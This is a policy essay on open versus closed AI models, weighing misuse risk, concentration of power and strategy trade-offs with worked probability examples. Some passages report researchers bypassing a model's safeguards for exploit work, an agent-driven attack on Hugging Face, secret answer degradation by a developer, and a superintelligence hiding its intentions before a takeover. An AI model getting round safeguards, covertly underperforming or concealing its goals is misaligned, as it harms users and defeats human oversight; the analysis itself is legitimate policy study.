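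The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do.

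On 26 June the government let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans only until 7 July. After that, still within a month of the model's release, they had to pay for it with credits.

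The legal precedent may matter more than the 19 days. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department treated a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI over the internet.

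If Fable 5 had been an open model, people who downloaded it in its first three days could have kept using it. But the government could still have told American cloud companies to stop running it for their customers, so only people with their own hardware would have been fully protected. That hardware is expensive. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion parameters. At one byte each, they nearly fill the memory of three H100 chips, which together cost about $94,000 at 2025 prices. A model with a trillion parameters, as some open models have, would need 13 chips, or about $400,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford this, but few households could. Households can run smaller models on their own hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that these matched the frontier of a year or less before.

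The users who lost Fable 5 could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. Having several closed companies to choose from protects customers fairly well against a decision by one of them, but less well against a government, which could give every American company the same order. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

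### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just come close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing research through distillation (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions, and considers the worry about them reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

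Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let organisations keep control of their data, adapt a model to their own needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. It says competition from open models lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Open models, it says, are safer in these respects because many more people can look for faults and defenders have tools as good as the attackers'. The letter acknowledges that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid restricting open models prematurely.

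More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Many of them would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as sharing Anthropic's wish for closer scrutiny of open models. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model, so OpenAI gave up little by signing it.

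Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply Anthropic published three days later, Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but thought openness was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. Alexander points out that much depends on the words "without dangerous capabilities". The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's support might soon cover only models well behind the frontier.

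### How good a model people can keep

A copy of an open model that nobody can withdraw is more useful if it is nearly as good as the best closed model. Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model that a new open one matches and counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its tests included 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows AISI's results beside Epoch AI's.

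| Measured by | Period | What was tested | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
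| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

There is no clear trend, partly because the tests differ. Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since the questions can end up in training data and developers can prepare models for them. *How far behind are open models* compared models across 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Neither figure accounts for closed models that companies have not released. AISI's mid-2026 result also came too early to show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

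An open model that lags by half a year is still useful for most work. The greater weakness is that the supply of new open models depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese. In Epoch AI's comparison from May 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on an index where GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service, even though it signed the July letter. Alibaba also offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, although it had published earlier Qwen models. Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, though Epoch AI lists its next two models as unrestricted.

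If a company stops publishing its models, people can permanently keep the copies they already have, but a copy that is six months behind the frontier will be 18 months behind a year later. The option to have a competitive model therefore depends on new releases, which Moonshot or the Chinese government could decide to end.

Open developers may also depend on closed companies more than their supporters acknowledge. Amodei notes that many of the companies he accuses of large-scale distillation publish their weights. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which is consistent with open developers relying on it heavily, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much they do. If they rely on it heavily, closed companies could widen their lead by policing their accounts better or by keeping their best models to themselves.

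### Chips, data and the price of a closed model

Open weights don't give people the data and computing power they also need to compete. In their *Nature* paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) examined models, data, labour, software tools and computing power separately, and concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. People can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but a few companies still have most of the chips and data needed to train the next one. Those companies can also benefit from improvements that others make for free. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) similarly reject the idea that AI is either open or closed, because different people control different components and can open some without the others.

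Amodei used the same argument in August 2026 against the charge that his proposals would concentrate power. According to Fortune (2026), he said that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running it takes so much computing, and that open models only shift the power to whoever has the most chips. The argument serves his interests as the head of a company whose models are closed, but it is hard to dispute as a description of who can train a frontier model.

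Forward Future's *No, Anthropic won't be the only company left* accepts that chips and data centres are the scarce resource but argues that control over them can change. For instance, more chipmakers could enter the market, and cloud companies could undercut one another. A better reply is that an open model can limit what closed companies do even if its users never train anything.

Suppose a closed model is worth $100 a month to a business and an open one is worth $80. If the open model costs $10 a month to run, the business can gain $70 by using it, so the closed company can't charge more than $30. Without the open model, the closed company could charge up to $100 unless another closed company undercut it, so the business benefits from the open model even if it never uses it.

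The example also shows when the objection is right. The closed company can charge $60 if chip owners raise the cost of running the open model from $10 to $40, or if the open model falls so far behind that it is worth only $50. The protection therefore depends both on competition among chip owners and on the open model staying close to the frontier. Both conditions seemed to hold in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

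A competing model that anyone can download puts pressure on a closed company's terms as well as its prices. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who wants more open research, describes a case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly make some answers worse when users seemed to be training a rival system, and dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Public criticism changed Anthropic's mind here, but companies have more reason to listen when their critics can switch to another model.

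Releasing open weights doesn't limit what a company or government does with a model it doesn't sell. If a few people planned to use an unreleased model to seize power, an open model several months behind would help others resist them only if the delay made little difference. Open weights are a good defence against high prices and arbitrary rules, but a weaker one against the lasting control that Forethought fears from a single project.

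### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps its model closed can block a dangerous use, ban a customer, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model, and it can still publish the weights later. Once it publishes them, it loses those controls. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous capabilities, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The safeguards on the open models AISI tested provided little protection.

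The June episode illustrates this too. Whatever the merits of the government's order, Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding a filter for every user at once. If the weights had been public, attackers could have declined the update.

The benefit of delaying publication depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a model would provide benefits worth 10 in each of the next three half-years, after which it is obsolete. It has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would do damage of 400. Publishing now is worth 30 minus an expected loss of 20, or 10. If six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting and then publishing only a safe model is worth 95 percent of 20, or 19. But if testing would reveal nothing, waiting and then publishing anyway is worth 20 minus 20, or zero, which is worse than publishing now.

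With reliable tests, waiting to release a model's weights is better if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2.6 percent. Most models fall far below that threshold, and delaying them would only deprive people of something useful. A model near the frontier in hacking or biology could plausibly exceed the threshold.

### How much harm open models add

The relevant risk is the harm a published model adds to what criminals could do without it. In some cases this seems small. Anthropic's tests after the June order suggest that attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't get from older models. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success in them may exaggerate what a model could do to a well-defended company. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next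 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

More worryingly, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, could study published security fixes for a web browser and produce working attacks before users received the update. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its systems. Having the same model doesn't help the hospital much if it lacks the staff to use it.

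Defence is harder still in biology. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He says tests should settle whether this worry is justified, and no such attack has happened. Alexander adds that past bioterrorists have been remarkably ineffective. The median number of deaths is zero among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents.

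Alexander expects open models to become too dangerous eventually, but he would wait for a small disaster before restricting them. Governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly after some damage has been done, so he thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. A superintelligence planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready. By contrast, hackers would cause visible damage long before they could bring down the internet, and AI that made bioterrorism twice as deadly would arrive before AI that made it a thousand times as deadly.

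Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks may be too rare to provide the warning in time. Attacks would go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly in about nine doublings. If their deadliness doubled every three months, that would take 27 months, and with an average of one attempted attack a year, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is about 89 percent. If it doubled every month, the chance would be only 53 percent. He thinks attacks would become more frequent as AI improved, which would raise both probabilities.

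Another problem with waiting is that a government couldn't recall the copies of open models people already had. After a disaster, it could ban new open models and order cloud companies to stop running the old ones, but the model that caused the damage would remain available, along with any better ones published since. This matters less for hacking, because software companies can fix the flaws a known model finds. For biology, the warning might come too late to be of much use. The evidence so far therefore supports a fairly relaxed policy on hacking risks and a stricter one on biological risks, even if the same model poses both.

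### What open models do to a pause or a lead

A pause would be harder to enforce in a world with good open models. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Those chips have enough memory to hold a model with more than a trillion parameters. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^22 operations of further training, the level at which the treaty would require approval, in about 18 days. Reaching the treaty's absolute limit of 10^24 would take about five years. So a small group could secretly modify a published model, for example by removing its safeguards, but would struggle to train a new frontier model from scratch.

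Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan to publish its work when he assumed that anyone with the right algorithm could run a frontier laboratory. He is somewhat reassured that training needs so many chips, which means someone with open weights can use a model but can't improve it much. That could change if published models became able to do AI research, because a hidden group could use them to look for methods that need fewer chips.

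Rules that slow only closed companies could make matters worse. Suppose American companies stopped for a year while open developers continued at their usual speed. With a lag of four to seven months, the best open models would take the lead within the year, and nobody could withdraw them. If open developers depend on distillation, they would slow down too, and the risk would be smaller. Even so, American policy in 2026 was moving in the wrong direction. The Next Web noted that the White House's voluntary framework for checking models before release covered certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

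Open release also makes a national lead harder to hold. An American company that published its best model would immediately give Chinese companies what they now spend months trying to copy, although the American company would keep its advantage in chips. This gives anyone who wants a lead as protection against China a strong reason to keep frontier models closed, but not a good reason to stop Americans from using Chinese open models. As Amodei points out, the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army and the security services, and a ban on American customers wouldn't prevent that.

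The founders of a joint project would intend to keep exclusive control of frontier AI, but they could not do so if outside developers kept publishing models close to the frontier. People who fear a single project would welcome such releases, while people who want one in order to slow down safely would have to forbid them.

### Choices between publishing and withholding

A developer could publish each model's weights some time after releasing it as a closed product. AISI regards the present gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A fixed delay would make that time predictable. But the right delay depends on the threat, since a company may need weeks to fix its software and a health system may need years to prepare for a new disease. A delay also protects nobody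 if other developers publish equally capable models sooner.

Amodei would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He hopes that new ways of training models in separable parts, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio, could make open models safer. He also admits that testing would work only if it were global and included China.

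A test needs a stricter pass mark for an open model than for a closed one, because an open model's developer can't correct a mistake after release. The stricter mark would favor closed companies, and Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks suspect scrutiny of open models is partly meant to do so. Whoever ran the tests could also abuse the power to block a release, a kind of power the Commerce Department used in June. Exempting models no more capable than those already published would reduce both problems and allow little extra harm.

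Konwinski instead wants a public research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He doesn't claim its budget would match those of the largest companies. It would let independent scientists study frontier systems without joining one of those companies, and they could decide model by model what to publish. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls for more effort to protect computer systems against AI attacks, which it argues governments and companies neglect while they concentrate on restricting access. Better defences would make models less dangerous however they became available, including through theft.

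Giving more people access to closed models is the easiest of these changes to reverse, which makes it safer but weaker as protection against concentrated control. The organisations trusted with Mythos 5 lost access on the same evening as everyone else. Legal rights could reduce that weakness. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. If officials had to give reasons and notice except in an emergency, and customers could appeal quickly, users of a closed model would have some of the security that owners have. They would still depend on the government obeying its courts, unlike someone with a downloaded copy and the chips to run it.

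## How the ranking of strategies changes with the assumptions

For each strategy, the table shows what supporters expect to happen without it, which loss they fear, whose options they want to protect, and what must still be true when someone wants to use those options.

| Strategy | What happens otherwise | Feared loss | Whose options | What must hold later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated halt | Companies race until one builds superintelligence | Humans lose control for good | Humanity's, including future people's | Someone can lift the halt, and it doesn't collapse first |
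| Stopping alone | Rivals may slow down too | The same | Humanity's, at the expense of whoever stops | The one who stopped can resume in time |
| Pacing | AI research automates itself at full speed | Models outrun safety work | Mainly those of governments and leading companies | The extra months go to safety, and officials act on the results |
| Democratic lead | China gets ahead | Authoritarian rule that nobody can undo | Those of the United States and its allies | The leader stays democratic and controls its own AI |
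| Joint project | Companies race, and one may win anyway | Haste, or rule by one company | Those of the member governments | Members can still overrule the project or leave it |
| Open weights | A few companies or officials control the best models | Permanent dependence on them | Those of users, small companies and other countries | New models keep appearing, and people can afford to run them |

The strategy that one side treats as the baseline is often the one another side proposes. Comparing the strategies fairly requires scoring them all the same way under the same assumptions, then changing those assumptions one at a time.

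### An illustrative example

Suppose a leading developer can race or stop alone, and we score each choice by the chance that humanity can still choose later. The example needs five probabilities, and all the values are illustrative:

- m is the chance of losing control of AI built at full speed.
- s is the chance of losing control after a slowdown that the rival shares.
- c is the chance that a leader who wins the race entrenches itself.
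- r is the chance that a rival who gets ahead closes off everyone else's options.
- q is the chance that the rival follows when the leader stops.

Racing preserves choice if humans keep control and the leader doesn't entrench itself, so it scores

(1 − m)(1 − c)

If the leader stops, the rival may follow, which leaves only the smaller danger s. Otherwise the rival races ahead, with the full danger m and the added danger r. Stopping scores

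q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − m)(1 − r)

Let m = 0.3, s = 0.1, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Racing scores 0.63. Stopping scores 0.9 if the rival follows and 0.35 if it doesn't, so stopping scores higher than racing only if q is above about 0.51. For someone who trusts the leader less and sets c at 0.4, the threshold is about 0.13. For someone who trusts the leader and thinks AI is easier to control (m = 0.1, s = 0.05, c = 0.1), the threshold is 0.72.

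In general, stopping wins if

q > (1 − m)(r − c) / [(1 − s) − (1 − m)(1 − r)]

The top line contains r − c. If the rival is no more likely than the leader to close off choices, the threshold is zero, and stopping wins if there is any chance the rival will follow. In this example, the case for racing rests entirely on trusting the leader more than the rival. An American official may well trust the leader more, but a Brazilian or Indian official may not. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of four leading American companies go ahead because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or the other chief executives, though they can't all be right about each other.

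The threshold also depends on what people learn during a slowdown. If they learn nothing useful, s equals m and the threshold rises to 0.8 for any value of m.

Publishing the best model's weights spreads power, which we can represent by halving c. It also adds a chance u of misuse that nobody can undo, so it scores

(1 − m)(1 − c/2)(1 − u)

Publishing beats racing if u is below 0.25 when c is 0.4, or below about 0.05 when c is 0.1. These limits are the same for any m, because m reduces both scores in the same proportion. Two people who both reject a slowdown could therefore agree completely about loss of control and still disagree about open weights. If publishing made it harder to keep AI under control, the limits would depend on m.

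We can add a joint project by assuming that a merger of the leader's domestic competitors cuts m by a third and raises c by 0.1. The table gives all four scores, with u = 0.1 and r = 0.5. The value of s is 0.1 in every row except the last, where it is 0.05.

| Assumptions | Race | Stop alone | Publish weights | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.3, c = 0.1, q = 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
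| m = 0.3, c = 0.4, q = 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| m = 0.3, c = 0.4, q = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| m = 0.1, c = 0.1, q = 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Each strategy comes first in one row of the table, and a small disagreement can reverse the order. Between the second and third rows, only q changes, from 0.3 to 0.2, and publishing overtakes stopping. The table is not a guide to which strategy is best, because some of the margins are tiny and anyone could choose numbers that favour their own strategy.

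### What people actually believe about the risks

Estimates of m vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's views, calls extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. It also quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton: 10 percent within 20 years and, in 2024, more than 50 percent. If we keep the other original values, raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for stopping from 0.80 to 0.31.

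Few people have estimated m and s on the same basis. Eli Lifland did so in a supplement to *AI 2040*, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reproduces his figures. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72 percent with a verified international slowdown and 25 percent with a race. That makes s 0.28 and m 0.75, and with c and r as before, the threshold is about 0.17. Setting s to 0.07 instead, the risk Greenblatt gave in 2025 for a plan with strong international cooperation, lowers the threshold only to 0.12.

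Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, and his co-authors disagree with one another. Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover in a race, while Ryan Greenblatt gives 55 percent. For the verified slowdown, the authors' estimates range only from 70 to 81 percent. With s set within that range, the threshold is 5 or 6 percent using Kokotajlo's estimate for a race and between 41 and 52 percent using Greenblatt's. Yet both helped write a plan that recommends the same international deal.

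They can agree because a deal differs from a lone stop. A leader who offers to stop only if the rival does, and otherwise keeps racing, scores

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − m)(1 − c)

With any of the values used so far, a conditional offer is better than racing whenever q is above zero. The five authors who gave odds put the chance of their plan happening at 3 to 15 percent, somewhat below the range Semafor reported. Those odds also depend on whether Washington proposes a deal at all, so they aren't estimates of q. But if q were that low, racing would be better than a lone stop under Lifland's figures, and a conditional offer would be better than both.

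This supports part of Alexander's complaint that a lone stop gives up the fallback plan for "infinitesimal increased chances" of a global pause. The best reply is that a company or country that stops may persuade a rival who would not be persuaded by an offer to stop. But with the original values, if a conditional offer has a 20 percent chance of success, a lone stop needs about a 61 percent chance to do better.

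### What the score leaves out

The score doesn't count benefits, so a century-long halt could score very well no matter how many lives were lost as a result. The score also doesn't measure what people do with their choices. Lifland gives the verified slowdown a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future.

Partial measures are also missing. Lifland estimates a 40 percent chance of avoiding takeover if the leading company uses some of its lead for safety, and 45 percent if domestic regulation buys extra time. Both are far below his estimate for an international deal but, if no deal is available, a large improvement on 25 percent.

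The example also treats stopping as a single, final decision, but a leader who sees the rival carry on can start again. If it restarts with its lead intact half the time, a stop that the rival ignores scores 0.49 instead of 0.35, and the original threshold falls from 0.51 to 0.34. A racing leader can also change its mind, until it builds something it can't switch off. A shared slowdown may not last. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* says that an indefinite halt might be better than its own plan, but that the halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

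The risk that a rival gains a permanent lead is probably correlated with the risk of losing control of AI, because AI strong enough to make a lead permanent is probably also harder to control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh differences in manufacturing, energy and alliances.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the mild one, m and s are 0.05, c is 0 and r is 0.2. In the extreme one, m is 0.55, s is 0.15, c is 0.2 and r is 0.8. The averages are the same as in the original example, and the overall threshold falls only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.48. But stopping never beats racing in the mild world, while in the extreme world it does if q is above about 0.36. If q is 0.45, a leader who doesn't know which world it is in does best by racing, which scores about 0.66. A leader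 who finds out first can race in the mild world and stop in the extreme one, which scores 0.69 on average. The difference is the quasi-option value of finding out before committing.

The comparison may also favor strategies that nobody has examined closely. A plan can look good in a table because its supporters have never had to describe, year by year, how it would succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, points out that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans as scenarios in nearly as much depth as his own.

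### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sort American strategy by facts about the world instead of probabilities. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the government. Their essay, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January, describes eight possible worlds that differ in whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

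| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible; perhaps seek a fragile restraint deal | Slow down alone if safety needs time |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Race defensively and prepare society for attacks | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | Fund long-term research and industry; spread American systems early | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
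| Limited AI, easy to copy | Publish or widely license safe models | Compete on adoption; open models probably dominate |

Most of the disputed strategies are sensible in at least one of these worlds. The essay also explains why some would fail in others. For instance, a single national project offers little security if rivals can quickly copy what it builds.

Whether China is racing is a similar question to q, but not the same one. A China that isn't racing might still refuse inspections, and one that is racing out of fear might gladly stop if the United States did. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so a policy suited to a China that isn't racing could cause it to start.

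Sullivan and Feldman keep two assumptions fixed across all eight worlds. The first is what counts as success: American security, prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies, together with an advantage over China. Someone in a country outside that group could accept every fact in a given world and still want a different policy. The second is how dangerous superintelligence would be. The essay discusses loss of control as something to manage but has no axis for this danger. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding one if superintelligence comes within reach. That seems too late, because the danger is one of the main reasons to slow down before then.

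Their method is more useful than any single recommendation. Officials should pick the world they think is most likely, test each policy against it, and then ask which policies also work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if their guess was wrong. CFG's *The future of AI* uses five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, for the same kind of test.

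### Steps that help under most assumptions

A plan that depends on many conditions is fragile, even if each condition is likely to hold. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent. By contrast, if three independent measures each had a 60 percent chance of being enough on their own, the chance that none was enough would be only 6 percent.

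People who recommend steps that suit everyone may not notice their own assumptions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, includes extending the American lead over China from about eight months to possibly more than two years. In the worked example, a longer American lead is attractive only to someone who sets c below r. Four other steps depend less on that judgment, though there is a serious objection to each.

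The first is the ability to verify what data centres are doing. It makes a conditional offer credible, and it helps a leader who has stopped decide whether to start again. A government that intends to race also wants to know how close its rival is. But no verification technology is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it, according to Fist and colleagues. They propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small computing clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught.

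The main objection to monitoring technology is the power it would give to whoever controls the inspectors. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, partial improvements in inspection can also make it harder for both sides to stop. These are good reasons to limit monitoring by law to very large sites and to test the technology before relying on it, but weaker reasons not to develop it. Without it, governments would have to either trust a rival or use much more intrusive inspections.

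Securing model weights against theft helps a leader keep its lead. It also helps a country that has paused, because a thief could otherwise continue from where that country stopped. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced state-backed hackers can steal weights today. They cite a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at enterprise scale, which is little compared with the cost of frontier AI.

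Security may achieve little if rivals can copy models in other ways, and Sullivan and Feldman accept that secrecy is of little use when copying is easy. Security could also hide abuses and prolong a leader's monopoly, which is a serious drawback for anyone who sets c high. A developer can reduce that drawback by guarding the weights while letting outsiders examine its tests and training methods.

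Outside evaluation is useful because everyone's ranking of strategies depends on how dangerous the models are, and companies have reasons to be optimistic about their own models. The objection, stated in Irving's title, is that the answers may come too late. Following a bad test can also be worse than having none. In the earlier example of the mild and extreme worlds, an uninformed leader should stop if q is 0.6. A perfect test would raise the score from about 0.71 to 0.75, because the leader could race safely in the mild world. But if the test wrongly classified the extreme world as mild more than about 41 percent of the time, the leader would do better to ignore it. Evaluators therefore need to report how often their tests miss known dangers, and until they can, a reassuring result should count for less than an alarming one.

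Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again instead of leaving it in place by default. A halt, an export ban, a joint project's monopoly or an emergency power to block models could each have one. People who fear a permanent ban and people who fear a permanent monopoly can both support expiry dates.

If a restriction on AI has an expiry date, the danger may outlast it, and a rival may simply wait for it to lapse. If a halt needed renewal every two years and each renewal had an 80 percent chance, the halt would have only a 41 percent chance of lasting ten years. One remedy is to replace a lapsed halt with a limit on the pace of AI development rather than with no rule. A joint project's monopoly, by contrast, should simply end unless its members renew it, though this rule would not restrain a project strong enough to ignore it.
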